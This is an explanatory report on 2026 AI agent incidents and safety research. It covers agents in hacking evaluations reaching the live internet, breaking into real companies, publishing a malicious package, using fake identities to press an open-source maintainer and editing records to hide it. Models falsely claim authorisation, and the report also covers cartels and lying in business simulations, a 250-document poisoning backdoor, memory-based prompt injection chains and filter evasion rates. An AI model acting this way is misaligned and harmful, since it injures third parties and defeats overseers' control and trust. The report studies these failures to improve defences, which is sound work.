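Anderson concludes from these experiments and the OpenAI attack that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. A group can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has. He cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents which each accept human correction can form a group that doesn't. Finding one copy of a model safe therefore doesn't show that a thousand copies sharing a workspace would be safe.

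Anderson is particularly worried about correlated failures. He thinks something in a shared environment, such as a file or a popular website, could suddenly make every copy in a large group misbehave. Many discussions of dangerous AI concern a model that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere, but a safety argument that rests on the model having no lasting hidden goal would miss failures triggered by the environment. Bad ideas can also spread from agent to agent, as they did through peer influence in July, although he cites research by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found this spread easy to mitigate for now.

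Training agents to get along better isn't simple, because rewarding cooperation may make them defer to a group that is doing something wrong, and rewarding competition may make them ruthless. Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to make the model resist hostile agents. When it left both out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. This is evidence that training causes such behaviour, and that a defence against manipulation may have made the model worse to deal with.

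### From staged conflicts to real ones

Anthropic created the conflict between the three agents by giving them incompatible orders, and made the sabotage possible by giving them administrator rights. The 98% is therefore the share of these arranged conflicts that ended in a truce, and does not measure how often agents in ordinary use get into such conflicts. The 2.4 million requests came from a single run, which shows that the failure can happen but not how likely it is.

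Comparisons between models are more reliable, because Anthropic put each model in the same situation many times. But it tested only Claude models and published the results as a blog post without a full paper or code, so outsiders can't easily check how much the findings depend on prompt wording. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude.

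The evidence for correlated failure is stronger than the evidence for frequent turf wars. Carlini's agents duplicated each other's work on a real project without anyone trying to provoke it, and Beaumaster and Schrater found shared errors in models from two companies. Anthropic also claims that agents behave more alike than people would, which is plausible, but it reports no results from human groups doing the same tasks.

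Anthropic says that behaviour it had observed in real deployments inspired the turf war experiment, but it doesn't describe any cases or say how many there were. Companies that run many agents on shared code could check for this behaviour by searching their logs for agents that stop each other's processes or revoke each other's access.

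## Tests in which agents reached the live internet unwatched

OpenAI's disclosure of July 21, 2026 prompted Anthropic to check whether its own agents had attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic found that they had done so several times since January without anyone noticing. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that agents in one of its tests had tried to deceive real people. The Anthropic and AISI tests measured hacking ability, and each agent was supposed to work alone.

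### A test environment left online

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. The review began on July 23, and by the next day staff had found three incidents, involving six runs. The earliest dated from April.

Irregular, a company that builds security tests, supplied the environments. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where to look. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse, to measure what the models could do without them. The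 models kept their ordinary safety training.

The fictional company in one exercise had nearly the same name as a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 made no progress against its intended target, found the real company online and broke in. In the most aggressive run it downloaded every user's email address, collected chat histories and deleted a user's account.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The model needed an email address to register, and at one stage it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

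The third incident involved an unreleased research model. Its environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours, so the model scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later identified the company as real and stopped.

Anthropic notified the affected organisations on July 27. The two it could reach had not detected anything.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, that the earlier search had missed. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to end the task, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it entered a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then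 searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### Internet access on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI let the agents use the internet so that they could download tools and so that the test would resemble what a skilled human attacker can do. It also disabled the developers' filters against hacking.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

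In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

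One agent also left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of these later agents. The runs were therefore not independent, so the gap between 9 in 43 and 1 in 35 is weaker evidence about the two models than it looks.

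The activity started on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI detected the activity in three days, much faster than Anthropic, which took months, but it was partly lucky. The alert came from general security monitoring, which might not have detected an agent that used only its ordinary connection.

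### Mistake, permission and break-out

Accidental internet access is the easiest kind to prevent, because someone can test the connection before the run. The test has to cover more than the agent's own machine, though. Anthropic's research model got online through the machines it was supposed to attack, so testing only the machine it started on might have missed the connection.

AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately, so there was no leak to find. It had isolated them from its other systems, and none tried to break through, but this did not protect people the agents could reach over the internet. An allowlist would probably have been enough if the agents had only needed to download tools. It is less suitable for a test meant to imitate an attacker who can use the whole web.

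A stronger sandbox matters most when agents break out, as OpenAI's did. It would not have helped the open-source maintainer.

### Why the models carried on

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was part of the simulation. Anthropic has since withdrawn that reading. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) faults the models for motivated reasoning (interpreting evidence so as to keep a convenient belief) and recklessness (being willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task).

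Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of recklessness. It described the company's site as real in its reasoning, counted 433 "real app users" and kept looking for the flag among their names. The model recognised that the system was real in all four runs but never stopped for that reason. It seems to have assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked, the model claimed to have authorisation 75% of the time. When asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that it had none.

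Anthropic also replayed the attack with and without small changes. With no changes, the model acted against the company in about 69% of replays. Adding a record that showed the business was several years old barely changed the rate, to 67%, because the model already accepted that the company was real. Plain statements about permission had a larger effect. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading pages or data. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

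Mythos 5 showed the motivated reasoning. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed 2026, and later assumed the security scanners were scripted actors.

To measure this bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, whereas the model in the run had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. The gap probably overstates the bias, because the copies saw none of the earlier context and presumably did not see the false statement about internet access.

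In a second, more convincing experiment, Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the system was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays with these signs, up from about 11% without them, but it carried on in about 45% of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live kept it from uploading the package by that route. If a false belief had been the whole problem, the weaker signs should have changed its behaviour too.

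In July, Anthropic's main reason for optimism was that the research model had stopped attacking by itself. In replays from the point where it stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would still be attacking after 100 actions in 57% of cases (0.945¹⁰).

Giving the model a working way to quit helped far more. When Anthropic told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6, which tried to quit eight times, might also have stopped if it had been given this option.

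### Possible causes in training

Anthropic couldn't find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it now says it was a mistake to remove training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. It had trained one version with these tasks but released another without them, because employees found that one more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model.

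Anthropic also ran something close to the comparison that OpenAI's account of its July attack lacks. It trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on 80 environments in which models could cheat, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, and none of the ordinary models did. This is good evidence that rewarded cheating can produce such behaviour. It doesn't show how much cheating is needed, because 80 flawed environments together give a model far more opportunity to cheat than a normal training run should.

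Newer models do better but still perform poorly. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

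### Monitoring, and the case for AISI's experiment

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees a lack of monitoring as the common failure. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, has defended AISI's experiment. These views are compatible, and there is some evidence for both.

Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so someone watching live would have had plenty of time. Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions between choosing its plan and publishing the package. AISI also had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran. But a monitor has to be hard to mislead. One that Anthropic already used would probably have missed the PyPI attack because it treated the model's written claim to be in a simulation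 as true, a weakness that matters for content filters generally.

There is a good case for testing models under permissive conditions. AISI exists to find dangerous behaviour before more capable models are in wide use, and it had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way. But the maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and AISI could have run the same test with someone watching. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

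The agents were also never told to avoid social engineering or to limit what they did online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### What Anthropic and AISI changed

Anthropic paused its hacking evaluations and has since resumed them with new measures, which it set out on August 31:

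- A classifier watches Anthropic's evaluations in real time for attempts to escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Evaluators should use a sandbox with no internet access by default and verify the set-up before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs begin.
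- Every prompt should state the targets, permitted actions and network limits. Anthropic wants instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", in place of claims about the environment that may be false.
- Evaluators should confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look elsewhere when a target is offline.

Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices and to monitor runs live. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a similar classifier to them.

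Explicit boundaries would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, but they may become less effective over a long run. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets just before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns separated the reminder from the step, it stopped 40% of the time. A rule in the opening prompt may have a stronger effect than a reminder, but some of these runs lasted about 2,000 actions.

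Much therefore depends on the classifier. Anthropic reports that it reliably catches the behaviour seen in these incidents. But Anthropic built it after discovering them, so this evidence has the same weakness as OpenAI's replays.

AISI is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that AISI no longer allows open internet access by default. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

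### METR's review

By September 9, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four of its incidents. The initial term is eight weeks, compared with the six days that outside investigators spent at OpenAI. METR gets access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the periods in question.

METR's list of updates showed no findings by late November, though the list also omits METR's August investigation of OpenAI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a separate document and relies on that document alone, so it doesn't independently check what happened in the incidents. AISI also plans to have METR review AISI's own case, and in August the two were still working out the review's scope.

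## Learning from the open web without supervision

The agents in those tests carried little from one run to the next, apart from the notes that some of them left online. Developers also build agents that keep what they learn, and a bad page can affect these agents long after they read it. Whether anyone can undo the damage depends on whether the text ended up in a conversation, a memory file or a model's weights.

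### Tay, March 2016

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the way 18- to 24-year-olds write on social media. It talked to people on Twitter and on the messaging services GroupMe and Kik. According to *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016), Microsoft built Tay from anonymised public data and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Tay also recorded its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people.

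Some users immediately set out to make Tay offensive. Often they just asked it to repeat what they wrote, and it did. But it also produced offensive replies without being asked to repeat anything. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Microsoft took Tay offline within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a company spokesperson who blamed "a coordinated effort by some users".

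The evidence that Tay learned racism from the internet is weaker than the usual account suggests. A program can repeat a sentence on request without learning anything, and nobody outside Microsoft knows whether Tay's repeating was a built-in feature or something it had learned. The reply about the Holocaust might have come from that day's conversations or from the public data Microsoft started with. An outsider would need a record of what changed in Tay, and when, to answer either question.

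Microsoft had given Tay safe, prewritten answers on some sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police, but this worked only for subjects that somebody had thought of in advance. Microsoft also had a reassuring precedent in Xiaoice, its Chinese chatbot, which had held more than 40 million conversations apparently without a major incident. However, Xiaoice's good record with ordinary users was poor evidence of how Tay would respond to users who were trying to break it.

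Microsoft apologised on March 25. Five days later it accidentally put Tay back online during testing, and the bot got stuck tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again and eventually released a different chatbot. Tay was simple to stop because it was a single service that one company could switch off.

### 250 poisoned documents

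Language models are also trained on text by strangers, though some time after it is published. Someone who wants to influence a model can publish pages and hope that a developer collects them. Planting text in training data to change a model's behaviour is called poisoning. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

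An experiment from October 2025 undermines that assumption. In a collaboration between Anthropic, AISI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. Larger models got proportionally more ordinary text, and the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text at random. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise, a hidden behaviour called a backdoor.

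The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size tested. The trigger raised perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, by more than 200. A rise of 50 already means noticeably worse text.

The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model, but this had little effect on the result, possibly because larger models can learn from fewer examples.

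Removing most of the bad text may therefore not prevent an attack. If an attacker gets 25,000 such pages into a developer's collection and a filter catches 99% of them, 250 remain, which was enough in this experiment.

Souly and colleagues also tested an attack more dangerous than making a model produce gibberish. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model from Meta, further to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. An attacker would find this harder to do from the open web, however, because developers often get such training examples from contractors.

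The experiment has important limits. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a safe assistant, and earlier studies are inconclusive on this. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, but the rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data.

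Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen page into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make it longer. But some sources are easier to get into than others. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. That share is nearly 1,700 times what was enough for the largest model in the experiment.

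Agents can also add text to future training data without any attacker being involved. OpenAI agents made roughly 17,000 edits to a German wiki on the open web, where a company collecting training text could have picked them up. The edits were probably far less harmful than the same number of poisoned documents, because they wouldn't all have trained a model to give the same response to the same phrase.

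### How a bad page gets into memory

An attacker who wants to reach one agent doesn't need to wait for a developer to train a model. Suppose the city official's research agent keeps notes between sessions, and one evening it reads a page that poses as the authority on Swedish road charges. The page gives false figures and tells AI agents to treat the site as their preferred source. The damage could spread like this:

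1. The agent saves a note that the site is the best source on Swedish charges.
2. The next morning, the program loads the note into the prompt with the agent's other notes. The page itself, with its odd address and missing author, is no longer there to arouse suspicion.
3. The agent starts ten sub-agents and tells each one to begin with that site.
4. The sub-agents' reports agree, so the false figures look well confirmed. The agent saves those too.

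If this happened every working day for six weeks, one page would have misled 300 sub-agents.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes persistent malicious text as a growing threat, because more and more of an agent's context survives between sessions. The text can sit in memory files, project instructions, shared work folders or the saved state of a scheduled agent, and the agent loads it again each time it starts.

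An orchestrator is safer if a sub-agent reads an untrusted web page for it and returns only a few structured facts, such as a price and a date. But if the orchestrator trusts the sub-agent's report more than it would trust the page, it is more likely to follow an instruction that the sub-agent relays from the page.

Anthropic gives success rates for prompt injection in general, but not for injections that an agent saves. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

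A low rate like this is less reassuring when the agent has memory. If an agent reads 1,000 hostile pages in a year, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Without memory, a successful attack would affect one session, but if the agent saved the injected text, the attack could keep affecting later sessions until somebody noticed.

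A model might also be more likely to follow a saved note than a web page. In an internal exercise in February 2026, one of Anthropic's researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with hidden instructions to steal login details. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 repeats. The model's defences check for actions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the instructions came from the user. A poisoned note could get past those defences in the same way if the model mistakes it for the user's own preference, although the exercise didn't test that.

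### Experience, agent networks and shared skills

An agent that saves whatever worked to persistent memory can become less safe even if nobody attacks it. It could record a workaround like the one OpenAI's agent used to change the time on a post, and it might try that workaround first in the next session. The effect is much the same as when training reinforces reward hacking, but the weights don't change.

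In the summer of 2026, agents reused one another's experience both in OpenAI's package store and in AISI's test, where later agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind. Once one agent had found something by luck or long work, the others could use it with almost no effort.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users do, though they also interrupt it more. They have moved from checking each step to watching for signs of a problem. A poisoned memory may produce few such signs, since the agent can work consistently from a false premise.

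Agent networks extend this exchange to agents run by strangers. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents post and reply to one another. Agents read these posts like any other web text, so an agent with persistent memory could save them. But a person can tell an agent what to post, so a strange conversation on such a site is weak evidence that agents are learning from each other. The July message board is much better evidence, because investigators could trace a discovery from one agent's message to another's actions.

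A company's own chat can accidentally work like such a network. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the successful prompt on Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

Agents can also load skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of task. People share skills in public libraries, so whoever writes a popular one can influence many agents. Anthropic's advice on outside tools also applies to skills. A user can read a tool installed on their own machine and keep it at a fixed version, but a tool that runs on someone else's server can change at any time after the user has approved it. Malware checks can miss harmful instructions because these can be ordinary English sentences. Anthropic gives the example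 of a connector to GitHub that passes every check and then loads a malicious project description into the model's context.

Shared material sometimes takes effect before anyone can review it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a downloaded project run code in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a command in them. Anthropic now delays this until the user has agreed.

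### The 10,000-agent mathematics run

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The agents proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The proof can be checked without knowing how the agents got the idea for it, and it is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. But people soon disputed where the idea came from.

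OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. OpenAI started it on September 1, after hearing rumours that two of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Its agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their groups. Agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI gave that result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Staff also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. The agents produced the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first of them had started.

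The rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had been working together privately on closely related problems and had put their unpublished drafts into Codex throughout the project. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the drafts, and he isn't accusing anyone.

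On September 8, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. The next day, it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training.

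The later statement is firmer but narrower. It covers only two months and mentions only Buckmaster's prompts. That period includes the pair's main breakthrough on August 15, but not the earlier part of a project that had taken most of a year. So the first statement may still hold for the older drafts.

There are also innocent explanations for any resemblance. Both efforts used a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which few mathematicians were pursuing, but the official statement of the prize problem includes that version, and OpenAI assigned every version to some of its agents. The underlying ideas come from published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which the agents could have found in their copy of the internet or the model could have learned in ordinary training. The rumour itself also suggested to OpenAI's staff that such problems were within reach.

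To distinguish between these possibilities, an investigator would have to trace ideas through 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. If a token is three-quarters of a word, one person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 700 years. AI models could read the material much faster, but with the errors that Wijk and colleagues ran into in July.

The logs cover only what the agents read and wrote during the run, so an idea the model learned in training would look like the agent's own. To check for this, an investigator would have to search the training data for distinctive passages from the drafts, which only OpenAI can do. De-identification makes the search harder because it removes the link between a text and its author to protect users. A stricter test would train the same model again without the drafts and see whether it still found the proof.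 That would be very expensive, and a single failure to find the proof could be due to chance.

### Which products learn from their users

Ordinary use of ChatGPT, Codex or Claude Code doesn't change the model's weights during a conversation, but users' text can be used for training later. According to the newsletter article *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI may train on personal ChatGPT and Codex content unless the user opts out, but excludes content from its business products and API by default. Whether a researcher's draft can be used for training therefore depends on the type of account and a setting the researcher may never have checked.

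Learning in batches is safer than learning on the spot, because the developer has time to inspect the data and test the new model before releasing it. But that time can be short. During the mathematics run, OpenAI moved its agents to a further-trained version of the model as soon as one became available. OpenAI doesn't say that this version had trained on the agents' own work. But a company could do that, and a mistake made early in a long project could then be trained into the weights before the project ended.

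### Safeguards and what they cost

The other safeguards depend on recording sources. Each saved note would carry the address of the page it came from, the date, a copy of the passage and the name of the agent that saved it. If the 1,000 document readers in the official's tree each kept ten pages of 5,000 tokens, the copies would take up only about 200 megabytes. Getting every agent to pass the sources along when it summarises is harder, and it makes reports longer and uses up the context that sub-agents were supposed to save. The records also contain whatever private material the agents saw, so somebody has to protect them. Knowing where a figure came from also doesn't establish that it is right.

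Logs have to include what an agent read as well as what it did. Anthropic points out that when a malicious page leads an agent to send data to an attacker, the action log shows only a successful, authorised request.

Experts broadly agree that agents should have traceable identities and be auditable. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include both among ten principles for managing agents, in a report on AI safety research from an international meeting in Singapore. They also warn that practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than others.

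Quarantine stores notes from the web separately from notes the user wrote. An agent could consult the quarantined notes as claims to check, but would not load them as instructions or pass them to agents that can send email or change files. The official would lose some convenience, since the agent would keep rechecking things it had already found. The strictest version saves nothing. For example, when Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat product, its files disappear after the session, which limits both the harm they can do and their usefulness. A research agent loses little by forgetting, since rereading ten pages costs about $2 at most. Forgetting would cost much more for an agent that has spent weeks learning a large program.

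A developer might release a note from quarantine once a second source confirms it. This helps catch isolated mistakes, but it doesn't help if both sources copied the same false figure or if two copies of one model misread the evidence in the same way.

In review before saving, a person or a second model checks what an agent has taken from a web page before it enters the memory file. If each of the official's 1,111 agents wanted to save one note and a person spent 30 seconds on each, the review would take more than nine hours. The reviewer's attention would also fade. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. A person would do better to review only the notes that change what an agent does, such as a preferred source or a standing instruction, and let ordinary facts expire after a few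 weeks. Anthropic expects automatic checks of memory at the start of each session to become more common, but these have the same weaknesses as any content filter.

Rollback, which means restoring an earlier state, is easy for memory files if the program keeps dated copies. If the official discovers on day 40 that the agent saved the bad page on day 10, restoring the copy from day 9 removes the page, but also a month of good notes. If each note has a recorded source, the official can instead delete the bad note and everything that came from it. Neither method retrieves a report already sent to the mayor or a copy of the note that another agent has saved elsewhere. Rollback also doesn't stop the same thing from happening again, as OpenAI found when its agents replaced the message board it had erased.

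Changes to a model's weights are much harder to undo. A developer can return to an older version and lose every later improvement, or retrain without the bad documents, which first requires finding them. If the other documents in the poisoning experiment were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model was trained on roughly one poisoned document for every 600,000 ordinary ones. More training on clean text might gradually remove a backdoor, but the developer would need to know the trigger to check that it was gone.

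## Whether content filters can contain agents

Repairing the damage from a harmful page is slow and sometimes impossible, so developers try to stop agents from acting on one. They mostly use content filters, which let agents keep working on the open web. Whether a filter that catches 99.9% of attacks comes close to containing agents depends on how many attacks there are, who writes them and how many agents read each one.

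### Where the filters go

Suppose the city official's Stockholm agent is about to read a page and then email a question to the transport authority. Its developer can put a check at four points:

- Before the agent opens the page, a program can compare the address with a list. A blocklist forbids the addresses on it and allows all others. An allowlist does the reverse, which makes it a form of containment.
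- Before the page's text enters the prompt, a classifier can look for hidden instructions. Anthropic says a small, fast model can do this job.
- Before the agent sends the email, another classifier can judge the proposed action. Auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, blocks actions that look dangerous instead of asking the user about each one.
- Before the agent's answer reaches a person or another agent, a check can look for private data or for instructions that don't belong there. Claude Code's scan of sub-agents' reports is an example.

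Checking an address against a list requires no judgment, but the other three checks estimate whether something is harmful, so they sometimes block harmless things and miss harmful ones.

### How often they miss

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked for. It wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Suppose each of the official's 1,111 agents runs 50 commands, and one command in a thousand is overeager. About 56 of the 55,550 commands are then overeager, and auto mode stops about 46 of them. It also blocks about 222 harmless commands, so more than four in five of its blocks are mistakes. Each mistaken block delays the work or leads the agent to look for another way to do it.

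Anthropic built auto mode because people were tiring of reviewing permission requests. Users approved 93% of these requests, but most of those they approved may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often users were wrong. To find out whether auto mode does better than people, Anthropic would have to give both the same actions to judge.

Prompt injection is harder to measure because an attacker is trying to get past the defences. In the May figures from Gray Swan given earlier, the attack success rate against Opus 4.7 was about 0.1% on one attempt and 5–6% after 100. For Fable 5.1, a September model, Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) gives rates of 0.1% on one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen.

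The September figures come from a different Gray Swan test, which grew out of public competitions like those Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they tended to work on more than one model. After fifteen attempts, the attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, and 24–53% of the time against most of the others.

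In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly in the chat and 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that an agent was processing, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The second rate is about 75 times the first. The two sets of attacks differed, so how the attacks arrived may not explain the whole gap, but agents that browse the web mostly face hidden attacks.

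These rates also depend heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after fifteen attempts. In September the rate was 4.8%, but by then the published results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic had changed how some requests were handled during testing.

Progress can also be uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the model got worse at resisting malicious text that users paste in. Anthropic's budget model has improved too, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). This matters for agent trees because a developer might well choose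 a cheap model for a thousand sub-agents that read documents.

### What the filters add

Gray Swan ran its September test without Anthropic's prompt injection filters. Other tests in Anthropic's system card compare Fable 5.1 with and without these filters. Each table cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without injection filters | With filters |
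| :- | :- | :- |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a desktop | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The attacker had ten attempts per scenario in the browser test and 200 in the others. All the tests used a filter on incoming text, and the browser test added a second filter on actions.

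Against the stronger coding attacker, the filter stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but it fully protected only two more scenarios. An attacker with 200 attempts needs only one to succeed, and at a success rate of 12.8% per attempt, five attempts give about an even chance of that. The test is deliberately harsh. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, and real attackers seldom know their target so well or get so many attempts unnoticed.

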